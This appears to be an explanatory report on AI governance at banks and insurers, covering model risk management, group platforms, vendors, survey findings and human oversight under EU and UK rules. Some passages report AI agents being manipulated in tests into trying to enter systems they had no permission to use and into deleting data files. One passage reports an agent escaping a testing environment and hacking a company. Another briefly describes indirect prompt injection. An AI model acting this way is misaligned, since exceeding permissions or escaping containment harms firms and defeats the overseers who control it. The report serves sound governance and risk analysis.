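# Human oversight, group-wide platforms and established vendors in the governance of AI at regulated financial firms

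## How regulated financial groups are organised and where AI governance fits

Banks, insurers, fund managers and payment firms use artificial intelligence to score loan applicants, detect fraud, handle insurance claims, write software and answer customers. AI governance is the set of rules, roles and checks by which a firm chooses its AI systems, tests them, monitors them in use and answers for the results. Most firms build it from existing resources: staff who oversee the systems, specialists and software shared across the corporate group, and products from established vendors. The firm's structure of companies, boards and control departments, which long predates AI, determines who is accountable for what.

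### The licensed company and its group

A financial licence belongs to one company. A corporate group is not a legal person, so it cannot owe a depositor money. A customer's claim is against the company that took the deposit or wrote the insurance policy, and that company's own capital absorbs the first losses. The supervisor, the public authority that licenses and examines financial firms and can order changes or impose penalties, therefore needs to deal with a named company that has its own board and accounts. That company is usually called the regulated entity.

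The Basel Committee, the international body that sets standards for bank supervision, gives a bank's board ultimate responsibility for strategy, financial soundness, senior appointments, internal organisation, risk management and compliance with the law in *Corporate governance* (2026). The board may pass some of its work to committees, but it keeps the responsibility. The Committee also defines "oversee" as "oversee and be satisfied with", which is more than receiving a report. These are guidelines, and each country applies them as its authorities see fit. Insurers, fund managers and payment firms follow other rulebooks, but under most of them the board also cannot delegate its responsibility.

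Groups complicate this. Suppose a large Dutch bank owns a national bank in Ohio with $40 billion in assets. The Dutch parent's supervisor is the European Central Bank (ECB), which also looks at the group as a whole and is therefore the group's home supervisor. The Ohio bank answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US authority that licenses national banks, and the OCC is the host supervisor. The ECB wants to know whether trouble in Ohio could damage the group. The OCC wants to know whether the Ohio bank is sound in its own right, including on the day its parent is not. (Had the Dutch bank opened a branch in Ohio instead, there would be no second company with a board of its own.)

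The Basel Committee divides the work between the parent's board and the subsidiary's board. The parent's board sets group strategy and risk policy, checks that subsidiaries comply with their local rules, and maintains relations with the home supervisor and the supervisors of all the subsidiaries. The subsidiary's board and managers remain responsible for managing its risks. They must check group policy against local law, amend it where the two conflict, and depart from it where following it would harm the sound management of the subsidiary. The subsidiary's directors owe their duties to the bank as a whole, whoever appointed them.

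That position is hard to maintain in practice, because the parent usually chooses those directors and often pays for the computer systems. The Committee therefore tells parents to give subsidiaries adequate tools and authority. It also notes that some national laws exempt a subsidiary from certain stand-alone requirements if the group has integrated it well enough, so the degree of independence varies by country.

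### Three lines of defence, and the life of a credit model

Each company's control functions are divided, as standard, into three lines of defence. Business units take risks and are responsible for them. Risk and compliance staff, who do not report to those units, monitor and challenge what the units do. Internal auditors check both and report to the board. Model risk management applies the same division to the models a firm relies on. The firm lists its models, has someone independent test them, approves them and monitors them.

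Three US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, jointly issued the fullest recent description of the practice, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in April 2026. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates, which excludes spreadsheet arithmetic. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, so it is best read as an account of good practice.

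An ordinary credit model shows how the steps fit together. The consumer lending unit of the Ohio bank wants to decide on personal loans faster, so it proposes a model that uses an applicant's income, debts and repayment history to estimate the probability of default within a year. The unit will earn the interest and bear the losses, so it is the first line. It starts by writing down what the model is for, because the choice of data, method and tests depends on that purpose. The bank also rates the model's materiality, meaning how much lending depends on the output and how important the decisions it supports are. A model with low materiality may need little more than an entry on a list and an occasional check. This model will influence decisions across a large loan book, so the bank takes it through every step in full.

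The developers then build and test the model. They hold back some past loans and check how well the model predicts which of those borrowers defaulted (out-of-sample testing). They repeat the test on loans from a later period (out-of-time testing), since a model that works for one year's borrowers can fail for another's. They also try other assumptions and methods. Lending managers, who know the customers, question results that look odd.

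People with no stake in the result then validate the model. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies call this work "effective challenge", and it requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to force a change. At many banks the validators work in the risk department, the second line, although the agencies write that the rigour of the review matters more than where the reviewers sit on the organisation chart. The validators review the design, the data and the developers' judgement calls, compare the model's predictions with actual defaults, and record its limits, which might include being unreliable for applicants with no borrowing history.

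A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If the business cannot wait, the bank can start using the model earlier under tighter controls, such as a cap on the loans it may influence. Whoever has the authority then approves the model, often with conditions, and the bank records it in an inventory. The inventory helps the bank see when several models depend on the same data or assumption and could all go wrong together.

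Monitoring starts once the model is live. Suppose the bank makes 10,000 loans to people whom the model gave a 3% chance of default. It should see about 300 defaults. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be the square root of 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97, or about 17, and chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 35 in either direction. If 450 borrowers default, something is wrong. The model may be badly designed, or a factory closure or recession may have pushed up many defaults together, since defaults are not really independent. The monitoring staff have to work out the cause, and the bank then adjusts the model's output, recalibrates the model or builds a new one. If the lending unit later wants to use the model for small-business loans, that new purpose calls for fresh analysis.

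Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the people responsible for these tests did them properly, without repeating any of the tests itself.

If the bank had bought its model, the vendor might withhold the code, the data or the method. The validators would then have to rely more on the vendor's documentation and on the bank's own comparison of predictions with outcomes. The agencies hold that the same principles apply to bought models. The Basel Committee likewise says that external risk models and ratings can be useful inputs, but that the bank remains responsible for assessing its own risks.

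### What generative AI and agents change

The procedure works because a credit model does one job, its output is a number, and within about a year the number can be checked against what happened. Generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content, meets none of those conditions. The US agencies excluded it and AI agents from their April guidance because they considered both "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to work out suitable controls from their general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use such systems.

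Michael Hsu, who headed the OCC until February 2025, described the difficulty in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre in London (2025). A valuation model can only calculate values and a risk model can only estimate risks, whereas a language model can answer questions, draft memos, write code and produce confident falsehoods. Hsu argues that standard validation techniques cannot be applied to language models, and that banks instead need "evals", which are sets of purpose-built tests for error rates, invented facts and gradual changes in performance. This may be slightly overstated, since independent testers and a written purpose are as useful for language models as for other models. But a language model's outputs largely cannot be checked against later outcomes. No later event shows whether a summary of a sixty-page loan agreement was accurate, so someone has to read the agreement to check.

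Open-ended input is also a problem. A language model takes in whole documents, rather than just numbers like the income figure in a credit model, and an attacker can hide instructions in those documents. This is called indirect prompt injection.

Firms also depend more on outside suppliers for generative AI than for credit scoring. Pedro Machado, an ECB representative on the board that runs its banking supervision, pointed out in *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (2026) that generative systems often come from a small number of large providers, run on cloud infrastructure and rest on general-purpose models that their users cannot fully inspect. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, noted in its June consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), that banks obtain credit-scoring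 models both from their own staff and from outside suppliers. A bank of moderate size can build a scorecard if it has to, but very few could train a large language model. Machado connected this dependence on suppliers with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs how financial firms manage technology risk and technology suppliers.

The largest change comes with AI agents, systems that plan and carry out actions with limited human direction. An agent can start a payment itself, whereas a wrong estimate of default has no effect until someone lends on it. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the final version of the FSB report, published in October, in which testers at a large life insurer found that they could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete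 data files. These were tests, so the case shows that agents can behave this way but not how often they do.

There is also some disagreement about whether agents should be treated like employees. Hsu mentioned this approach, with managers and permissions for agents, as a possible starting point. The FSB's June draft recommended something similar under the name "synthetic employees". As The Express Tribune reported in *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB dropped that recommendation from the final text and warned instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

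All this makes it hard to say which department should be in charge of AI. Banks have separate controls for models, software and services they buy, and Hsu observes that a product such as ChatGPT is all three. A bank can apply its existing procedures and set up a committee to coordinate them, merge the procedures for each use, or write a separate framework for AI. Hsu thinks it is too early to say which approach is best. It can also be unclear who the first and second lines of defence are, for example when a bank's programmers use an AI coding tool to rewrite old software. As a result, Machado reports, ECB supervisors keep finding responsibility scattered across IT, data scientists, business units and control staff, with no clear framework of accountability. Machado maintains that AI "does not dilute responsibility", and the rules on boards support that view.

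### Three arrangements in one assistant

Human oversight means that people supervise what an AI system does. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make the decision before the output takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in or stop it. A group-wide platform is built or bought once by a parent or service company and used by several companies in the group. It can be an AI system, a catalogue of models or an access point. A vendor product comes from an outside supplier. The legal boundary between group-wide platforms and vendor products is not always sharp, because many regimes treat a sister company that supplies a service as a third-party provider, just like an outside firm.

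A firm often uses all three at once. Say the Dutch parent builds an assistant on a commercial language model and offers it to every bank in the group. Loan officers in Ohio use it to summarise applicants' files, then read the summaries and decide. The officer is the human in the loop, the assistant is a group-wide platform, and the underlying model is a vendor product. The vendor then updates the model, and the summaries start to omit guarantees that applicants have given for other people's debts. The parent's specialists tested the update only on Dutch loan files. The summaries still read fluently, and the officers in Ohio can't see that anything is missing. The Ohio bank makes some bad loans, and its board has to explain them to the OCC.

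The most contested point is whether the loan officer would have caught the omission. A reviewer who knows the customers can notice what no test covered, but may also have forty files to clear by evening and be using a tool that is usually right. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the FSB's June recommendations on oversight as a response to the limits of human review at scale. In October, however, the FSB called for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and for clear triggers at which an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune.

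People also dispute who controls what the group built. The Ohio board must depart from group policy where local law or prudence requires it. It is less clear that the board could have had the assistant tested on American loan files, or postponed the update, since the staff who understand the assistant work in Amsterdam for a different employer.

Formally, the Ohio bank answers to its supervisor for how it uses the vendor's model. There is disagreement over what that responsibility amounts to when the bank cannot inspect the model. Machado holds that a bank does not truly control a model whose behaviour it cannot explain in terms that are meaningful for its decisions. Hsu would put more weight on testing what the system does and being able to fix what goes wrong. A bank can partly do this from the outside, if it learns of the update in time.

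## What firms have chosen so far

The Ohio bank used a vendor's model, with specialists at its parent company and a loan officer at the end of the process. Surveys suggest that many firms have similar arrangements. The most detailed evidence comes from Luxembourg, where a large share of banks and fund managers belong to foreign groups. Between June and August 2024, the country's central bank, the Banque centrale du Luxembourg (BCL), and its financial supervisor, the Commission de Surveillance du Secteur Financier (CSSF), surveyed 537 licensed firms, and 461 replied. The BCL published the results the following May in its *Thematic review on the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

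The survey had an 86% response rate, so firms that are keen on AI can't have skewed the sample much. But fund managers made up 57% of respondents and banks 22%, there were no insurers, and more than half of the firms had 20 employees or fewer. Percentages of all respondents therefore mostly describe small fund managers.

### Where the specialists work

Many of these firms depended on their groups for technology well before AI arrived. About 46% had handed their entire IT function to the group, and 39% had no IT staff of their own in Luxembourg.

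Half of the respondents, 231 firms, were using AI, testing it or planning to test it within a year, and only they answered the detailed questions. Of these, 55% had a dedicated AI team only at group level, 3% had one only in Luxembourg, 5% had both, and 37% had none. The Luxembourg teams had fewer than ten people. Among banks, payment firms and e-money issuers, 57% reported a group team of more than ten people, up from 34% in the previous survey. Recruitment is probably part of the reason firms rely on group teams, since about a quarter of the firms had trouble finding AI staff on the local market.

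Investment was also mostly at group level. In 2024, 46% of all respondents said that only their group invested in AI and distributed ledgers, while 4% invested only locally. More firms expected a rise in local AI spending than in group spending over the next two years. The CSSF and the BCL suggest that groups invested first and that their subsidiaries were now using the results.

These figures locate the expertise. They don't show whether a Luxembourg subsidiary can have a group model tested on its own customers, or can refuse an update. The answers on local controls are more informative, and they are mixed. Only 43% of the AI users and planners had a formally approved AI policy. Among banks, payment firms and e-money issuers, 82% involved information security staff in overseeing AI but only 63% involved the risk function, normally part of the second line of defence. (Compliance staff may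 have filled the gap at some of them.)

Smaller firms were also fairly relaxed about public chatbots. Across the whole sample, 64% of firms let some or all of their staff use tools such as ChatGPT, and 60% of those firms had no policy covering the tools. Banks were stricter, and 54% blocked access altogether.

### In-house systems on bought models

The survey also had a voluntary part, in which 168 firms described 402 uses of AI. Just over half were already in production, and 92% were for internal use only.

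For machine learning, the family of methods behind most credit and fraud models, firms had developed 76% of the uses themselves or with outside help. For generative AI, 51% of the uses came from outside, mostly as off-the-shelf products.

Vendors play a larger role than even that suggests. Some 75% of generative AI uses relied solely on commercial models, and another 11% combined commercial with open-source ones, so 86% involved a commercial model. Since 49% counted as internal developments, at least 35% must have been both. A firm that says it built its assistant in-house will often mean that it wrote the instructions, document search and screens around another company's language model. Firms had further trained the model for their own needs in only 15% of cases.

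Firms also seem to have left some of the checking to the model's provider. When asked about measures against bias, they answered "not applicable" for 40% of all uses, and 72% of those uses involved generative AI. The CSSF and the BCL suspect that firms expect the provider to deal with bias, and warn that firms that use the system may need their own measures.

### Nine uses in ten with a human in the loop

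Firms reported a human in the loop for 90% of the uses they described. The BCL review sets this beside 77% in the previous survey, but that survey covered only banks, payment firms and e-money issuers. For the same kinds of firm the 2024 figure is 88%. The comparable figures for other measures moved in different directions:

| Banks, payment firms and e-money issuers | Previous survey (2021–22) | 2024 |
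|---|---|---|
| Firms with AI in production or development | 30% | 43% |
| Firms with no dedicated AI team | 15% | 24% |
| Uses with a human in the loop | 77% | 88% |
| Uses with good or very good auditability | 81% | 55% |
| Uses with good or very good explainability | 70% | 54% |

The rise in human involvement may be a sign of awareness and growing maturity, as the CSSF and the BCL believe, but it may also reflect a change in what firms use AI for. The previous survey ran from October 2021 to January 2022, before commercial generative AI products arrived. By 2024 the most common uses were searching and summarising documents, automating processes, writing text and running chatbots. Someone who asks for a summary normally reads it, which already puts a human in the loop. Firms reported a human in the loop for 162 of 173 search and summary uses, 103 of 107 text-writing uses and 72 of 75 translation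 uses. (A single use could fall into several categories.) A survey with many such uses will show a high rate of human involvement even if no firm has added a reviewer to any decision that mattered before.

Some other kinds of use were less likely to have a human in the loop. Of the 107 chatbots and virtual assistants, most of which served staff rather than customers, 22 ran without one, as did two of the six credit-scoring systems. Six is a small number, and the firms did not say what the two systems decided or what other safeguards they had. However, the EU's AI Act treats scoring individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, and the CSSF and the BCL say that such uses need a thorough review against the Act's rules on human oversight.

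The question was also loosely worded. It contrasted full automation with a human "involved in critical decisions", which is broader than requiring a person to approve each output before it takes effect. A loan officer who signs off on every decision fits the description, and a manager who sees only disputed applications might too.

The falls in auditability and explainability are harder to interpret. Auditability means being able to trace a system's main actions and gather evidence after an incident. Explainability means being able to give reasons for its output. Firms scored their own systems from one to five on both, and the table counts scores of four and five. Generative AI accounts for 71% of the uses with weaker explainability scores, so more complex systems are one likely cause of the decline. The CSSF and the BCL suggest that auditability scores may also have fallen because firms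 had gained experience and were scoring themselves more realistically. If so, the earlier 81% was too high, and firms may have been no stricter in 2024 when they answered the question about human involvement.

Whatever the cause, the two trends are a bad combination. A reviewer who can't find out why a system produced a result has less information for deciding whether to overrule it. If an error gets through, poor records make it hard to tell whether the reviewer could have caught it.

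Monitoring is similarly split between old and new technology. Banks, payment firms and e-money issuers tracked performance over time for 88% of their machine learning uses, excluding firms that didn't know or thought the question didn't apply. Across all uses and all firms the figure was 56%, and many of the unmonitored uses involved generative AI.

### Thirteen large banks describe their controls

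Between May and August 2025, the ECB and national supervisors held meetings of three to four hours with each of 13 banks from nine European countries. Supervisors could ask a bank what it meant by "human in the loop", which they couldn't do with a questionnaire. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) summarises what the banks told them. Ten of the banks used AI for credit scoring and ten for fraud detection, so most did both.

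Nine of the 13 had placed AI risk wholly within their existing risk management function, one had a dedicated unit for all AI risks, and three had some other arrangement. This fits the general habit of extending old procedures to AI. However, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that about half of the banks had also introduced a dedicated AI policy or committee. Some had created a Chief AI Officer role or given certain staff a veto over new uses. Singh and colleagues add that oversight by the second and third lines of defence may still need work.

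Most of the banks had built their own credit and fraud models, often with open-source code or outside data, and hosted them with cloud providers. At the larger banks, internal centres of expertise did this work. This will often be the same arrangement as in Luxembourg, where the experts sat with the group, because a model that a parent company builds in-house is a group model for its subsidiary.

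None of the banks used generative AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. For credit scoring, they cited cost, development time and doubts about whether they could trust it. They also did not let models keep learning after deployment, so the model in use stays the same as the one the validators tested. The workshops therefore describe the kind of AI that banks' established procedures handle best.

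Even so, the banks disagreed about what human involvement meant. In credit scoring, the model usually advised a person who then decided, but banks often automated small retail loans. In fraud detection, an investigator followed up the system's real-time alerts, or a person reviewed the case afterwards, for instance when a customer complained. Some banks took "human in the loop" to mean only explaining a credit decision to a customer who asked, after the decision had taken effect. Such a bank could truthfully report having a human in the loop in a survey like Luxembourg's.

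The ECB says the effectiveness of these governance structures is "yet to be measured". It presents the document as the banks' own account, not a supervisory assessment, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so small a sample. The supervisors also chose only banks already using AI for these purposes, so the sample excludes less experienced banks.

### More vendors, more agents

Adoption has since grown substantially. More than 90% of the banks the ECB supervises directly now use AI tools and 85% use generative AI, according to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for euro area finance ministers in November. In the Luxembourg survey two years earlier, 32% of banks described a use of generative AI.

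Luxembourg's fund industry seems to have moved at least as fast. *ALFI Survey Finds 97% Use Generative AI, Only 19% Advanced* (Chronicle.lu, 2026) reports the main result of the trade association ALFI's first survey of AI in asset management, published on 5 November 2026. The gap between 97% and 19% suggests that most of this use is still basic. In mid-2024, 29% of the country's fund managers had described a generative AI use to the CSSF and the BCL. The 29% and 97% can't be read as a trend, since it is easier to tell a trade body that you use a tool than to describe a specific use to your supervisor.

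The newest British figures are more useful on vendors. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), published on 26 October 2026, is the fourth survey of the sector by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* that adoption had reached 86%. Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that third-party AI was present in 53% of high-materiality systems, the ones that matter most to the firms.

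The British figures give little support to the expectation that firms would buy in minor tools and keep important systems in-house. They don't prove a rise in the third-party share, however, because the survey from two years earlier, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), measured that share across all AI uses, important or not. It found that a third of them came from third parties.

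Only 24% of the firms surveyed claimed a deep understanding of their third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the vendor's own assurances about safety. These figures come from *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that drew on a Financial Times report of the survey. US regulators advise a much stronger check, which is to compare a bought model's predictions with outcomes. Limited understanding was already a problem in the 2024 survey, where nearly half of the AI users among the 118 firms had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, as Finextra reported in *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

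The British firms were cautious about agents. About 80% had deployed them, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected to let them execute trades within a year. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, so 2% is perhaps two firms. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself.

The broadest survey is also the least representative. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 352 financial firms around the world, along with 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Participation was voluntary, so firms keen on AI were probably more likely to answer. More than half of the financial firms were fintechs (young technology-based companies), and over a third had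 fewer than about 50 employees. Of the financial firms, 63% ran internal processes on outside foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI), and 76% used OpenAI's models.

In the Cambridge survey, 55% of firms worried about losing human oversight. The figure was 60% among traditional institutions and 42% among regulators. In Luxembourg in 2024, human oversight came near the bottom of a list of 16 possible challenges, but that question was about present difficulties rather than risks. Still, it's plausible that firms worry more now that agents are spreading, and 52% of the Cambridge firms were at least piloting them.

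Firms and regulators also disagreed about who should be accountable when AI goes wrong. The most common view among regulators, held by 38%, was that the regulated firm should bear primary responsibility. Only 18% of firms agreed. Firms most often preferred to decide case by case (35%), and another 22% wanted shared accountability, which only 9% of regulators chose. These opinions don't change a board's legal duties, but a firm that expects to share the blame with its vendor has less reason to test the vendor's product thoroughly.

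### How far to trust firms' own answers

Nearly all of this comes from firms describing themselves, which is good enough for some questions. A firm knows whether it has an AI committee, whether its data scientists work in Luxembourg or Paris, and whether it pays for a commercial model. Inventing a committee would also be risky, because the supervisor that receives the questionnaire can ask for the minutes. So the surveys are decent evidence that group teams, commercial models and human reviewers are widespread.

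Firms' answers are less reliable where they require judgement or technical knowledge. Luxembourg's firms rated only three of their six credit-scoring systems as high-risk under the AI Act, though the Act classes the scoring of individuals as high-risk. They also gave that rating to two fraud or money-laundering systems, although the Act exempts the detection of financial fraud. The final text of the Act was new at the time, which partly excuses these ratings. Firms also said that 47% of their generative AI uses had been trained only on internal data. This is very unlikely to be true of systems that run on commercial language models, and the BCL review suggests that the firms overlooked the provider's training data.

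If a firm can be wrong about where its model came from, its belief that its reviewers are effective deserves at least as much doubt. Two banks might both require an officer to approve every AI recommendation on a loan. At one, the officer reads each file and rejects a dozen of 400 recommendations. At the other, the officer approves all 400 in a morning. Both banks can truthfully report a human in the loop. The dozen rejections don't show which bank is safer, because nobody knows how many of the 400 recommendations were wrong. To learn how well the officers review, someone has to give them recommendations with known errors and count how many they catch.

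Few firms are likely to have such numbers. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 55% of firms, and 76% of the large ones, found it hard to measure the value AI brought them, even though they have a strong commercial reason to do so. The benefit of a working control is harder to measure than profit because it consists of losses that did not happen.

A new survey of Luxembourg's financial centre began around 20 November 2026, as Paperjam reported in *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA*. Its results are not out yet, and the 2024 survey took about eleven months from launch to publication. The ECB held further workshops on banks' use of AI in 2026, according to a Bloomberg story that PYMNTS relayed in *European Central Bank Gauges Lenders' Risks From AI*. The ECB appears to have published no findings from them so far, and the November 2026 issue of its *Supervision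 Newsletter* has no article on the subject.

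## Reviewing each decision or answering for the whole system

The 13 banks that met ECB supervisors in 2025 used "human in the loop" for anything from a loan officer who decides each case to an employee who explains a refusal afterwards. The loose wording reflects a disagreement about what human oversight is for. Supporters of case review want a person to make or approve every decision that has serious consequences for someone. Supporters of system-level control think people should set the limits within which a system decides, check its results in bulk and keep a way to stop it, with a named executive answerable for the whole system. Most firms will do some of each, and will still have to choose which cases go to a person.

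### The case for a person in each decision

The argument from responsibility predates modern AI. In 1992, while drafting the EU's first data protection law, the European Commission warned that a computer's output can look so objective that the person in charge gives it too much weight and abdicates responsibility. On this view, turning down a mortgage is something a bank does to a customer, so someone at the bank should know about it and be able to justify it. An employee who signs without reading falls as far short of this requirement as full automation does.

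Customers also need to be able to contest a decision. Suppose a bank refuses a nurse a loan because its model treats her night-shift pay as temporary income. A loan officer who has read the file can explain this, and she can respond with a contract that guarantees the shifts. If the bank gave her only a credit score, she would not know what to contest.

A model may also misjudge unusual cases because it learns from past borrowers. Few of them will have spent a year off work with cancer and then returned to the same job on the same salary. The model registers a gap in income, but an officer can find out the reason and phone the employer. Because such applicants are rare, getting every one of them wrong would hardly change the model's average accuracy, and the validators' tests could miss the problem.

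These reasons don't all require a person at the same moment. An appeal would give the nurse a hearing. It would help the cancer patient only if he appealed, and he may assume the bank was right.

### How case review works

Reviewing every decision is expensive. Suppose the Dutch parent bank receives 20,000 online applications for personal loans a month in the Netherlands. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take officers about 3,300 hours a month, the work of 22 full-time staff. The bank would probably send officers only some of the applications.

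The simplest routing rule sends an officer every loan above a set amount, such as €25,000. Another sends the less clear-cut cases, based on the model's estimate of the chance of default. The bank might approve automatically below 2%, refuse automatically above 12%, and give an officer everything in between. If 15% of applications fall in that band, the officers have 3,000 files and 500 hours of work, which three or four people can manage. But a very low or very high estimate can still be wrong, especially for applicants unlike those in the model's training data. A careful bank therefore also sends officers cases for reasons that don't depend on the score, such as a recent break in income.

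A screen with only a score and two buttons gives the officer little help in judging an application. A better screen also shows the applicant's documents, the factors that lowered the score and the model's known weaknesses. The bank can also hide the score until the officer has recorded a first opinion, which takes longer but produces a more independent view.

Officers must also be able to overrule the model in practice. In its June 2026 draft, the FSB calls oversight meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". If an officer who disagrees with the model has to write a paragraph and defend it to a manager, while an officer who agrees clicks once, most will learn to agree. The FSB suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. Paying officers by the number of files they close discourages careful review.

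Cases beyond an officer's authority go to a senior credit officer or a committee. The escalation rule needs to set a deadline and specify what happens if it passes without a decision. If silence counts as approval, a busy committee will approve many cases without meaning to.

Finally, the bank logs the model's version and output for each case, along with what the officer saw, what the officer decided and why. The FSB's draft recommends tracking overrides and using the patterns to improve the system and the review. If officers overturn a third of the refusals for self-employed applicants, for instance, the model probably assesses irregular income incorrectly, and the bank can fix that for everyone.

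### What EU law requires

EU law gives case review its firmest legal support, but it asks for less than a human decision in every case.

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those used for credit scoring and for pricing individuals' life or health insurance. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine.

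Article 26 covers the deployer, such as a bank that has bought a scoring system. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions, keep its logs, and suspend its use if a serious risk appears. A financial firm that complies with the governance rules in EU financial services law counts as having met the monitoring duty.

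Neither article requires a bank to have a person approve each loan. The Act does require something close to that for remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers therefore knew how to require case-by-case approval but did not do so for credit.

Banks also have more time than they expected. The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, which the law firm Cooley describes in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. The postponement covers the sections of the Act that contain both articles. The new date for credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, and *Digital Omnibus on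 Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, so for now it matters more. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must let the customer obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. An automatic refusal can thus be lawful if a person is available to review it afterwards. How strictly to read "necessary" is disputed, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed clarifying that an automated decision can be necessary even where a human could have made it.

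In guidelines of 2018, the EU's data protection authorities advised that a decision still counts as "solely" automated if the human involvement is only a token gesture. Under this advice, a bank couldn't avoid the rule just by adding an employee who presses a button. The reviewer would need the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency could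 say that it had decided nothing and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The court rejected SCHUFA's defence that a separate party made the decision, because it looked at how far the score determined the outcome. A bank can partly measure this from its override logs. The court did not say how often a lender must depart from a score before the score stops being the decision. No simple percentage would work, since a very accurate score should rarely be overridden.

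Britain has since moved away from this model and closer to system-level control with a right of appeal. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most significant automated decisions as long as the firm offers safeguards, including human intervention on request. The Act keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

### The case for controlling the system as a whole

Case review may not be workable, even if the nurse deserves a hearing. A fraud system has a fraction of a second to decide on a card payment while the customer waits. The FSB said in June that an AI agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal, and that monitoring its decisions in real time becomes impractical as use grows (TechInformed, *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*).

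If an agent needed 300 steps to settle an insurance claim, a person who spent 30 seconds approving each step would spend two and a half hours on the claim, perhaps longer than settling it by hand would take. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, about 26% of claims (1 − 0.999^300) would contain at least one error. Some of those errors would leave no trace in the final result, so a person who checked only the result would miss them.

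Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB had similar doubts about relying on a human in the loop and thought it more important to retain overall accountability. The FSB's draft followed about three weeks later. The Asian Banker noted that major banks were by then increasingly using agents in fraud detection and payments.

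The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, held three industry roundtables in late 2025. According to the trade publication QA Financial, firms liked the PRA's flexible rules on model risk but suggested that existing ways of managing that risk might not be sustainable as autonomous systems spread. This supports system-level control only indirectly, because the firms were talking about model risk management in general. They also have a stake in the question, since they would bear the cost of any extra review.

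In another version of the argument, people's jobs will change whatever regulators prefer. The Mills Review studied AI in retail finance for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British firms treat customers. The review describes an "autonomy spectrum". TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* explains that people start as operators who use AI as a tool, then plan and act with it, then take recommendations from it, and eventually set boundaries, grant permissions and oversee outcomes.

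System-level control starts with limits, because they work even when nobody is watching. A payment agent might have a cap of €200 per payment and €50,000 per day, a fixed list of payees, and no access to customer records it doesn't need. If it goes wrong overnight, the bank loses at most €50,000 before staff arrive. The payment system has to enforce the cap, since the agent may not follow an instruction. The Express Tribune reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

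Staff then check a random sample of finished cases. If 1% of the Dutch bank's loan decisions are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance falls to 26%, and the bank needs nearly 3,000 files to get back to 95%. That is still far less work than reading all 20,000. But staff will find the errors in a sample only if they can recognise them. Sampling alone also corrects few errors. At an error rate of 1%, about 200 applicants a month get the wrong decision, and a sample of 300 includes about three of them. The bank can help the others only if those three cases reveal a common cause.

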